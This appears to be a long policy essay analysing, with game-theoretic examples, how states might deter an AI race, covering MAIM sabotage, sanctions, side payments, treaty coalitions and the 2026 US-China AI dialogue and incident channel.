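The second row reflects an objection by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. If a state would be about as badly off giving up a project as losing it to sabotage, it may as well try. The third row shows that the prize of world dominance makes deterrence even harder, since only a nearly certain attack would stop a state from trying.

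Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which means threatening to make an action fail, from deterrence by punishment, which means threatening harm that would outweigh the gains even if the action succeeded. MAIM relies mainly on denial. MIRI argues that denial would be too weak here and that states would have to threaten broader attacks, as in the last row of the table. Punishment could deter even if the chance of disrupting a project were lower, but it would also make a wider war more likely.

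Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still be useful against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend resources on protection and might avoid the methods its rivals feared most. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, it would also reveal its intentions. This is a good case for sabotage as a way to gain time but a weaker one for MAIM as a deterrent, since Hendrycks and Khoja concede that the race might continue under attack.

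### Deciding to attack

A state that can sabotage a rival's project may still decide not to. Suppose the state would lose 100 in a defeat and 150 in a war, and expects a 50 percent chance of defeat if it does nothing. Sabotage would lower that chance to 30 percent, reducing its expected loss by 20, but could start a war. If the risk of war were 10 percent, the expected loss from war would be 15, and sabotage would be worthwhile. If the risk were 20 percent, the expected loss would be 30, and the rival would have reason to think a threat of sabotage was a bluff.

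The target can try to raise that risk. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This is almost the reverse of MAIM, which fails if such threats deter sabotage.

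The motive to attack also depends on whether nuclear weapons would still protect a state that lost the race. In the Perry World House collection, James Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole arsenal, and that dozens of warheads might survive. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), however, warns that a state could be slow to repair a weakness. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. AI might find a way around such a system faster than its owner could replace it. A government confident in its arsenal has little reason to risk a war over a rival's data centres, so protecting the arsenal may be a safer way to reduce the danger than preparing to attack the data centres.

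Governments also regard training AI as normal and missile attacks on data centres as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, as ideas about nuclear weapons did. There are signs of this change in policy debate. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (September 2026) describes a paper by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, on what the United States could do if China were about to develop AGI first. The options include sabotage and, as the last and most dangerous, bombing. TechRadar also mentions Iranian missile strikes on Amazon data centres. Neither the paper nor the strikes are good evidence of what one nuclear power would do to another.

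### Keeping the conflict limited

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a ladder of escalation that begins with minor interference. Each step would show that a state was serious and give its rival a chance to stop. Such a ladder can make a threat credible even if nobody would deliberately start the war it could lead to. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, recalls how the strategist Thomas Schelling explained this with two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to burn them both, but each can make an accidental fire more likely. The one less willing to bear the risk may then give way.

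The threat works only if the danger is real, so states cannot remove all the risk without losing the power to coerce. Delaney points out that China does not seem able to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear. Disputes over other issues could add to the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Delaney adds that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting there.

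Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful, when neither superpower could escape retaliation by attacking first. Under MAIM, both rivals would prepare to attack first on uncertain evidence, producing what he and his colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the nuclear case. A first strike disarms the other side with probability π and gives the attacker V. Otherwise retaliation costs it D. The strike itself costs I, and waiting is worth about 0. Attacking pays only if

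V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

If I is 1, D is 100 and π is one half, the prize must be worth more than 102, and if D rises to 200, more than 202. The prospect of greater destruction therefore makes waiting more attractive. But waiting is less safe in the paper's AGI race because, as Hunter Ash also argued, the loser cannot retaliate. Applying the nuclear formula to sabotage shows that it is a limited substitute. If a racing state that fails loses only a project worth 10, with the other numbers unchanged, a prize above 12 is enough to justify the attempt.

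Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics take the nuclear comparison too literally, because MAIM depends on disabling a project in advance and so requires neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out the attack. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and expect it to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They also argue that any race to superintelligence would tempt states to attack, and that clear thresholds and regular talks would make those attacks less likely. The Iranian comparison is limited, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. But their last argument is fair, because rejecting MAIM would not remove the motive for sabotage.

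Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, stay roughly level and make their societies more resilient. He would hide, disperse and harden the systems that MAIM's supporters want to leave exposed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience and does not try to restrict the pace of AI progress. These plans may make war less likely, but they do much less about a race in which either side could lose control of its own system.

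### Sabotage in Root's sequence of games

The threat of sabotage is supposed to keep states from racing in MAIM, but both states actually carry out sabotage in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma that Root begins with.

In a numerical example with values that are not Root's, each country gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage each other. If only one sabotages, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. Each country therefore gets 1 more from sabotage than from cooperation, whatever the other does.

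Root next adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Suppose such a weapon is worth 10 to the country that gets it first and −10 to the other. If both countries make the same choice, they have equal chances of getting it first, so the expected gain is zero. If only one sabotages and has a 70 percent chance, its expected payoff rises by 4 and its victim's falls by 4. The saboteur now gets 9 and the victim −3, so sabotaging a cooperating rival is worth 5 more than cooperating, up from 1.

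In Root's analysis, repeated play also intensifies the rivalry, possibly because lost growth and research accumulate, so the benefits of early sabotage last longer. The possibility of a pre-emptive strike intensifies it further, because a country that cooperates may lose its chance to respond.

Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that accumulate and fall on both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. Suppose that, in the example, each country that practises sabotage adds a loss of L to both, perhaps by driving its rival into hurried and secret work. Without the wonder weapon, cooperation is the better choice if L exceeds 1. With it, L must exceed 5. Shared danger can therefore support cooperation, but only if it outweighs the military advantage. Root connects the resulting cooperation with non-proliferation, which would require less of the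 two countries than a joint halt, since each could keep developing its own systems while both tried to stop others from acquiring them.

### Sanctions and export controls

Governments can also penalise racing economically. Sanctions restrict trade or finance, and export controls keep particular goods, such as advanced chips, from a rival. Both are slower than sabotage and less likely to start a war. How much they affect a rival's choice depends on what happens when it complies.

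The table shows State A's payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with a penalty of 2 that lasts either until A restrains or indefinitely.

| | No penalty | Penalty ends when A restrains | Penalty continues regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A races, B restrains | 6.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| A restrains, B races | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| A's better choice | Race | Restrain | Race |

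A penalty that continues whether or not A restrains makes A poorer but gives it no reason to hold back. Doubt about whether restraint will end the penalty can also weaken A's incentive. If A thinks there is only an even chance of relief, it faces an expected penalty of 1 even when it restrains. A then does best to match B's choice, so a penalty that should have secured A's restraint still leaves the two states with a problem of trust.

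An export control can still slow a rival without changing its choice about whether to race. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a state trying to win the race has reason to hold back its competitors as well as speed up its own work. A control meant to keep the lead would continue even if the rival adopted every safety limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends chip controls to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and those would have to continue whether or not China raced. A government that wants to use chips as leverage would therefore need to separate the restrictions it will lift from the ones it intends to keep.

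That leverage may also decline. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026) models how the cost of copying an AI capability falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, which widens the gap between the number who want it and the number the controls are meant to allow. If a capability cost $8 billion to reproduce and the cost halved every year, an actor willing to pay $1 billion could afford it after three years. An offer to lift a control is probably worth most while the target still cannot easily do without the goods.

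### When threats support an agreement

MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence to work. The target must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing a certain line, and the other side must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The target must believe that the other side has the means and the will to respond. It must also expect the response to harm it more than the action would benefit it, and it must take such harm into account when deciding. MIRI considers the lack of a clear, monitorable line MAIM's main weakness. It suggests drawing the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Inspectors could monitor these more easily, though the limits would delay some of AI's benefits.

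The comparison of penalties suggests that, for a threat to work, complying must also make a state safer. Suppose a state loses 2 if its rival attacks, and poor intelligence leads the rival to attack 80 percent of racing states and 60 percent of compliant ones. Racing then adds only 0.4 to the expected loss, less than the 0.6 that a state gains in the earlier prisoner's dilemma by racing against a rival that holds back. If inspections changed the two rates to 95 and 5 percent, racing would add 1.8, which also exceeds the 1.6 gained by racing against another racer. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. The same threat can therefore fail or succeed depending on how well the state making it can tell compliance from cheating.

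Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can lead to the necessary inspections, because states would rather accept transparency than live with the risk of sabotage. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to secure them. The state could threaten targets that are easier to identify, such as assets unrelated to AI, but its rival would have good reason to resist that as blackmail. Limits on chips partly avoid this problem, because governments can already learn a good deal about large factories and data centres without a rival's help.

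Even with inspections, the commitment problem would remain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes other countries' fear of "trampling", meaning that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. Delaney suggests building American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to replace them with systems that lack this rule. But he doubts that Washington would accept such a firm constraint.

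Mazarr's proposed pledge against attacking AI projects could help, but an unconditional pledge would also protect a state that broke an agreement. A pledge that protected only states within verified limits would keep the threat against violators and reward compliance with greater safety. It might also be easier to defend at home. Wildeford and Delaney warn that negotiating in response to a Chinese threat could look like giving in to blackmail. An American president could more easily accept mutual limits as a response to the danger of AI itself.

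## Payments, clubs and entry rules that make joining worthwhile

Besides using threats to make racing less attractive, governments can make restraint more attractive by paying a reluctant state, reserving privileges for members, or writing a treaty that takes effect only if that state signs. Whatever they offer, the agreement works only if each state is better off joining than staying out and better off complying than cheating.

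A state may join a treaty and later leave it, or it may never join. Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, but found its target costly and withdrew in 2011, as Harstad (2024) recounts in *On International Cooperation*. International law expects governments to keep the treaties they sign, but Barrett (1998) points out in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that no norm obliges them to sign.

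Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states comply with treaties because of the legal norm that treaties must be obeyed, and that sanctions are seldom needed. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because states avoid deep agreements. Barrett shows that even if every state complies with the agreements it joins, deep agreements can fail because states decline to join them.

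### Paying the state that would lose

Suppose an agreement would be worth 1.5 to the leading state in AI and −0.3 to the follower, which would lose its chance to catch up. The follower would refuse, although the two states together would gain 1.2. If the leader makes the follower a side payment of more than 0.3 and less than 1.5, both do better by joining.

Concern about relative gains narrows the range of payments both states would accept. If each state subtracts half of its rival's net gain from its own, the follower needs at least 0.7 and the leader will pay at most 1.1. If each subtracts all of its rival's net gain, both would accept only a payment of 0.9. Each would then gain 0.6 and be indifferent to the deal.

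The payment needed to persuade a state to sign can also change while governments negotiate. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the United States about seven months ahead of China and notes that the incentive to sign may be sensitive to this gap. A state that is behind but catching up will therefore want a larger payment next year.

Paying states for restraint also rewards them for being reluctant to cooperate. Harstad describes a similar problem in climate talks, where a country that has already invested in clean energy can expect a stricter target because cutting emissions costs it less. Countries that foresee this invest less before they negotiate. A government hoping to be paid for slowing its AI programme would have reason to look determined to race and to put off safety rules it might otherwise adopt.

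The timing of a payment determines which of the two tests it helps with. In the main example of *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries pay for monitoring during a pause, and each expects half of the control over advanced AI if they race. The agreement is then worthwhile until month 18.9. If the leader instead expects 55 percent, the follower gains less from restraint and has more reason to cheat, so the agreement lasts only until month 10.8.

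That model doesn't include side payments, but its formulas can show their effect. Suppose the leader promises the follower 0.2 at the end of the pause if neither has broken out. Compliance becomes more valuable to the follower, and the agreement again lasts until about month 19. If the leader instead pays the 0.2 at the start, the follower keeps it even after cheating. The leader then has less to spend on monitoring, and the agreement lasts only until about month 9.

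A promise to pay after a decisive breakthrough is worth little, however. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. If a state's utility is the square root of its share, for example, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.20. But the winner would have no incentive to pay once it had superintelligence. Instalments paid during the pause avoid this problem because the leader still needs the follower's restraint when each one is due.

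### Benefits that do not arm a rival

States can compensate each other with things other than cash. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* uses the term "benefit sharing" for efforts to widen and speed up international access to what AI produces. In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, access and profits.

AI services suit this purpose because they can cost the supplier much less than they are worth to the recipient. If a medical model is worth 0.5 to the follower and costs the leader 0.1 to provide, the leader keeps more of its gain than it would by paying cash. But if chips worth 0.5 gave the follower a 5 percent chance of later inflicting a loss of 30 on the leader, their expected cost to the leader would be 2, more than the whole agreement is worth to it.

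| Benefit | Possible military use by a rival | Can the supplier withdraw it after a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Money or a share of profits | Buying chips or weapons | Only future payments |
| Monitored access to a model | Limited, if the monitoring works | Yes, at once |
| Computing time in the supplier's data centre | Some, if the supplier cannot see the work | Yes, at once |
| Chips delivered to the recipient | Training and running military models | No, unless the chips have built-in controls |
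| Model weights | Copying and adapting the model without limit | No |

Monitored access to a model is the safest of these benefits for the supplier to provide, and it gives the recipient a continuing reason to comply. But it leaves the recipient dependent on a foreign government, which conflicts with technological self-determination, one of the usual reasons for benefit sharing that GovAI lists. A state that wants independence will prefer its own chips, which are harder for the supplier to take back. Negotiators could offer access first and deliver chips gradually as the recipient builds a record of compliance.

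Safety research is another benefit that rivals might share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares it to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but share safety information, and argues that some advances in AI safety give little competitive edge. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious, asking whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm.

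By those criteria, a common format for incident reports looks fairly safe. A method for making models follow instructions more reliably is harder to judge, since it could prevent accidents but also make a military system more useful. Joint work on finding dangerous abilities is riskier still if the partners have to exchange working examples of cyberattacks. Shared safety research is also a weak reward for joining, because a government that published its results could not keep them from a state that broke the agreement.

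The incentive to restrain depends on that ability to exclude. *Against racing to AGI* includes a table in which the added benefits of cooperation raise each state's payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. A state that races alone gets 3, two states that race get 1 each, and a state that restrains itself alone gets 0. The game is then a stag hunt, and restraint is the better choice if a state thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to restrain itself too. But if a state racing alone also received the extra 2, it would get 5, and racing would again be the safer choice.

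### Why large coalitions lose members

Payments between two states are simpler than an agreement among many, where each state would like the others to bear the burden. Barrett models this as a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players. Suppose that a state loses 2.5 by restraining itself, and that its restraint gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. No state would restrain itself alone, but if ten did so together, each of the ten would have a net gain of 7.5.

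Barrett assumes that members jointly choose what is best for them as a group and then carry out that choice. Two members would race, because restraining would lose them 0.5 each, but three would restrain, because each would gain 0.5.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves | Would a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4 | Yes |
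| 10 | 7.5 | 9 | Yes |

A coalition of three is stable because if one member leaves, restraint is no longer worthwhile for the other two. They give it up, so the state that left gains nothing. A coalition of four is unstable because a member can leave knowing that the other three will continue their restraint. This is true whether the world has four states or two hundred.

With ten states, three would restrain themselves and get 0.5 each, while the other seven would get 3 each without doing so. The total is 22.5 out of a possible 75. Each state would rather be one of the seven, so joining becomes a game of chicken, in which the states that refuse first leave restraint to those that decide last.

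A coalition is stable when its number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit. If the cost rose to 9.5, all ten states would join, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett concludes that many states can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small.

As long as no third state can build the dangerous systems, free riding is a smaller problem for the United States and China than for the parties to a climate treaty, because neither can leave without ending mutual restraint. If restraint meant giving up 1.5, each of the two states would still have a net gain of 0.5 when both restrained themselves.

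The size of a coalition also limits its ability to punish cheating. Suppose one of three members races for a year, then offers to make amends by restraining for a year while the others race. The other two get 1 each if they accept this punishment and 0.5 each if they forgive the cheat and resume restraint at once, so they will punish. With four members, the others still get 1 each from punishing but 1.5 from forgiving, so a cheat can expect forgiveness. In this example, a treaty that can credibly deter states from leaving needs nothing more to deter cheating.

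Harstad considers compliance harder to secure than participation. The other states respond when one stays out, but if one joins and secretly cheats, they keep restraining themselves until they discover it. In the coalition of three, a state that refuses to join gets 0, while one that joins and cheats gets 2 a year until it is caught. Harstad's view fits advanced AI better, because an undiscovered breach may bring a decisive lead and because punishing a cheat with a year of racing would endanger everyone.

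Real agreements often have many more members than these models predict. One explanation is that modest treaties attract more states. In a model that Harstad discusses, each country chooses how much to contribute, and each additional unit costs more than the last. If members choose what is best for the whole group, at most three countries join. If they give each other's interests half the weight of their own, the coalition can reach five members, and if they give them one tenth, it can reach 21. Each member contributes the same amount in all three cases, so the 21-member coalition contributes the most in total.

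This reasoning applies better to emissions than to AI, because emissions add up across countries. Incident reports from a hundred small states would not make up for unrestricted training runs in the two leading states.

### All-or-nothing entry rules

Negotiators can try to make every state indispensable by agreeing that the treaty binds no one until all have joined. In Barrett's ten-state example, each state then gets 7.5 if it completes the treaty and 0 if it blocks it, so all ten should sign.

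But if one state refuses, the other nine get 6.5 each if they go ahead without it and nothing if they abandon the treaty. They have good reason to change the rule, and if they do, the state that refused gets 9. That state can foresee this, so the threat to abandon the treaty is not credible. Barrett finds that such a threat is credible only if the number of states is no more than one plus the cost of restraint divided by its benefit. In this example, that limit is 3.5.

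Many treaties take effect only once a minimum number of states have joined, and Barrett observes that they usually end up with more than the minimum. He suggests that in most cases the minimum helps states coordinate but does little to stop free riding. A government may sign more readily if it knows it will not have to act until enough others have signed.

States may also hesitate to leave a coalition if they expect others to follow. Harstad describes models in which countries look ahead and can leave but never return. Under these assumptions, coalitions of three, six and nine are stable in the ten-state example. Each member of a coalition of six gets 3.5. If one left, two more would follow, and the first to leave would get 3. Nine of the ten states could therefore stay in. This depends on the ban on returning, which members would be tempted to lift for any state willing to restrain itself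 again.

The answer changes if one reckless state can endanger everyone. Suppose each of ten states gets a benefit of 10 if all of them show restraint, and nothing otherwise. If one refuses, the other nine would each lose 2.5 by continuing to show restraint. Their threat to abandon the treaty is therefore credible, which gives every state a reason to join.

The same fact lets each state demand payment for signing. The last to sign could demand up to 7.5 from each of the others, and if two states both waited to be last, the treaty might never begin. An all-or-nothing rule is therefore more promising for a superintelligence treaty than for a climate treaty, but only if it requires signatures from just the few states able to build such a system, since requiring any others would only add vetoes.

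### What the Montreal Protocol did with trade

The 1987 Montreal Protocol brought nearly every country into an agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barrett attributes this partly to favourable payoffs, since the benefits of a ban were so large compared with its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other acted. But poorer countries needed more persuasion, and factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

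The Montreal Protocol's side payments made a ban on ozone-depleting chemicals more attractive to poorer countries. Its restrictions on trade with non-members made producing the chemicals outside the treaty less profitable. Barrett credits the threat of these sanctions with deterring free riding and helping to enforce compliance. The Kyoto Protocol had no such mechanism.

In the ten-state example, once three states have joined, staying out is always worth 1.5 more than joining. Suppose an outsider loses 0.3 for each member that stops trading with it. With three members it loses only 0.9, so it stays out. Once there are six members the loss is 1.8, and every remaining state does better by joining. A minimum of six members would help, because no state would have to restrain itself or give up trade while the club was too small to attract others.

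Trade restrictions on non-members also reduce members' trade, so outsiders may expect members to lift them. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions were more credible because they directly benefited members by keeping production from moving abroad, which would have undermined their own bans. Restrictions on advanced chips could work similarly by making it harder for a developer to escape the rules by moving to a non-member. However, a model can be sent across a border as a file, which customs checks will not detect.

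The payoffs are also less favourable to cooperation on AI than on ozone. An industrial country could give up ozone-depleting chemicals without fearing that a rival would use them to dominate it. And because the United States already limits China's access to advanced chips, a threat to cut off that trade is weaker than it would be between open trading partners, and an offer to restore some of it might be more effective.

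### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty exchanged

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five states as nuclear powers. The other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty affirms their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.

Members also gain assurance that their neighbours have accepted the same limits. A government that wanted a bomb mainly because a neighbour might build one could value this more than help with a reactor. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, which suggests neither benefit was enough for states that saw nuclear weapons as essential to their security.

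Civilian technology is a risky reward because a state can keep it after it stops complying. Members may leave the NPT with three months' notice. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI treaty that rewarded members with chips would carry the same risk. If it offered monitored access to models instead, a departing state would be left with much less.

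*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a similar treaty for AI and how governments could encourage states to join. The exchange should appeal most to states that are far behind, which would give up training runs that few of them could afford and gain services they could not easily build themselves.

An NPT for AI would do much less to limit the race between the United States and China. Both would presumably be among the states that kept the most advanced systems, so the treaty could slow the spread of dangerous AI while their race continued. The nuclear powers' promise to disarm is a poor model for restraining the leaders, because the NPT sets no deadline for disarmament and gives the other members no practical way to enforce it.

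### Chip access and shared laboratories

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues that applies the trade approach. An International Artificial Intelligence Organization would certify states that met common standards and restricted their trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China both took part, other countries would have a strong incentive to join.

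It matters that rival suppliers both take part, because either could undercut the other. Suppose access to chips is worth 3 to a smaller state and the attached safety duties reduce that value by 1. If there is only one supplier, the state gains 2 by accepting. If a competing supplier offers slightly worse chips, worth 2.5, with no duties, the state takes those instead. Each supplier then has reason to relax its conditions to win customers, unless the two agree on a common minimum.

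The same rivalry could also lead states to share benefits more generously. *International Agreements on AI Safety* mentions a suggestion by Claire Dennis and colleagues that leading states may want to share AI resources to gain more of the world market. A government with that motive would have less reason to cut off a customer that neglected its safety duties.

Other proposals would have states develop AI together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and a Multinational AGI Consortium among the names suggested for such projects. If members shared what a joint laboratory produced, being first would bring less advantage. In the RAND model, reducing that advantage turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Members that raced on their own would also risk losing their share.

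A shared laboratory makes both tests harder in other ways. To join, a leader would have to show its best methods to its rivals. A member could then use those methods in a secret project at home. The host state might also seize the laboratory when a breakthrough was close. Members could limit this danger by dividing the chips among several countries and requiring joint approval to run the largest systems, though a government that seized its own portion would still have a head start. A laboratory confined to safety research would expose less, but exclusion from it would also be a smaller penalty.

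### Middle powers and states that would host evaders

Countries behind the two leaders can also affect whether an agreement works. Writers on AI often call the more capable ones middle powers, although *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the term has no settled definition. Some control a part of the supply chain that the leaders cannot quickly replace. For example, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips is in the Netherlands.

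Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the executive council would at first include only the United States and China. States with significant power or particular leverage over AI development could join later, but membership would stay small so that the council could act quickly. This fits Barrett's finding that small groups hold together more easily. A middle power outside the council would still have to enforce rules it had not written, so it might ask for access to models, protection or a vote in return.

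Middle powers could also help rivals that do not trust each other. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls them technological swing states and argues that those with credible institutions can mediate and certify when the great powers cannot verify each other's capabilities or promises. But a country that depends on American chips or military protection may seem biased to Beijing even if Washington considers it neutral. Having two countries certify together, one acceptable to each side, could reduce that suspicion, but more outsiders would learn each side's secrets.

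A state with no AI industry can undermine an agreement by hosting developers who want to avoid it. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) calls such places regulatory havens, and suggests that AI safety institutes could make them less likely by sharing their standards and the evidence behind them. This would help with companies that move because countries' rules conflict, but would do little about developers that want no rules at all.

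Paying havens to join a treaty becomes more expensive as more of them join. Suppose developers evading the treaty would pay a total of 10 for somewhere to work. Five competing havens would get 2 each, but if four joined the treaty, the fifth could collect the whole 10 and would want at least that much to join. Controlling chips would reduce this cost. If developers could bring or buy only a tenth of the chips they needed, and so would pay only a tenth as much, the last haven would earn 1, and a modest offer of access to models could be enough to bring it in.

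## What states have agreed, and how much it binds them

Governments keep most of the agreements they sign, but this may only show that they avoid agreements that would require them to change much, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. Both largely complied, but they added thousands of warheads, which the freeze did not limit.

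Downs, Rocke and Barsoom also argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Suppose two states each slow their AI programmes by an amount x. Each state loses x² a year by slowing and gains 4x from its rival's slowing, so mutual restraint is worth 4x − x² a year to each. A state that cheats for a year avoids the loss of x² and still gains 4x. If its rival then suspends the agreement, the cheating state loses 4x − x² for each year of suspension.

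| Depth (x) | Yearly value to each state | Gain from a year of cheating | Suspension needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 7 weeks |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 months |
| 1.5 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 7 months |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 months |

Both states would do best with a depth of 2. But if neither can credibly threaten to suspend the agreement for more than four months, they have to settle for a depth of 1. They would then comply perfectly but still lose a quarter of what they could have gained.

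Abram and Antonia Chayes read the same record more hopefully. They thought most breaches come from unclear wording, a government's inability to keep its promises, or the time it takes to change policy. They proposed clearer rules, regular reporting and practical help. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where a treaty on missile defences banned early-warning radars. Moscow claimed the radar was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty permitted. After six years of American complaints, it admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

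That case supports the Chayeses' view that persistent argument can work without retaliation, but the radar was never finished, and Soviet policy had changed a good deal by 1989. The dispute also took six years, and a state that discovered a secret AI programme might not have that long.

The two accounts fit different AI promises. A government may fail to report an accident because the company responsible never told it, and clearer rules would help with that. But a government that secretly restarts a forbidden training programme knows the rules, and is likely to stop only if it expects to end up worse off.

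### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The most important test so far is an agreement Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Washington in September 2026. American and Chinese officials had held a formal dialogue on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes its results as modest. The channel did not survive the change of American administration, mainly because of how it was staffed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

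Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Their officials then discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The table compares the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese version in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

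| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Super intelligence" (SI) | Artificial intelligence |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI-related incidents |

The two versions differ mostly in vocabulary. Trump prefers "super intelligence" for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. He wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's Foreign Ministry replied only that it respected the American wording. The terms could still matter in a dispute, because a government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident could argue that the system involved was far from superintelligent.

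Both versions leave out nearly everything that would make the channel binding. Neither government has publicly defined an incident or named the offices at each end of the line. They have not set a deadline for warnings or decided whether accidents at private companies count. It is also unclear whether a government must use the channel. The Chayeses would expect gaps like these to cause problems even between well-meaning governments.

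Neither leader presented the agreement as a limit on development. On the morning of the talks, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's published remarks were warmer about cooperation. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he calls for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control, but he proposes no limit on Chinese development. He also says the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which sounds like an objection to American export controls.

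### What happened in November

Before the next meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

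Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. It is unclear whether their officials also held a separate round of the dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on safety risks, but it mentions neither a round of the dialogue nor the incident channel. The leaders' meeting may itself have been the promised exchange, as The Korea Times had suggested in September. If so, the two governments met their deadline. Neither has announced any exchange of testing methods or an opening date for the channel.

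The one new result came the next day, when Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account includes only the general principle that AI must remain under human control. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

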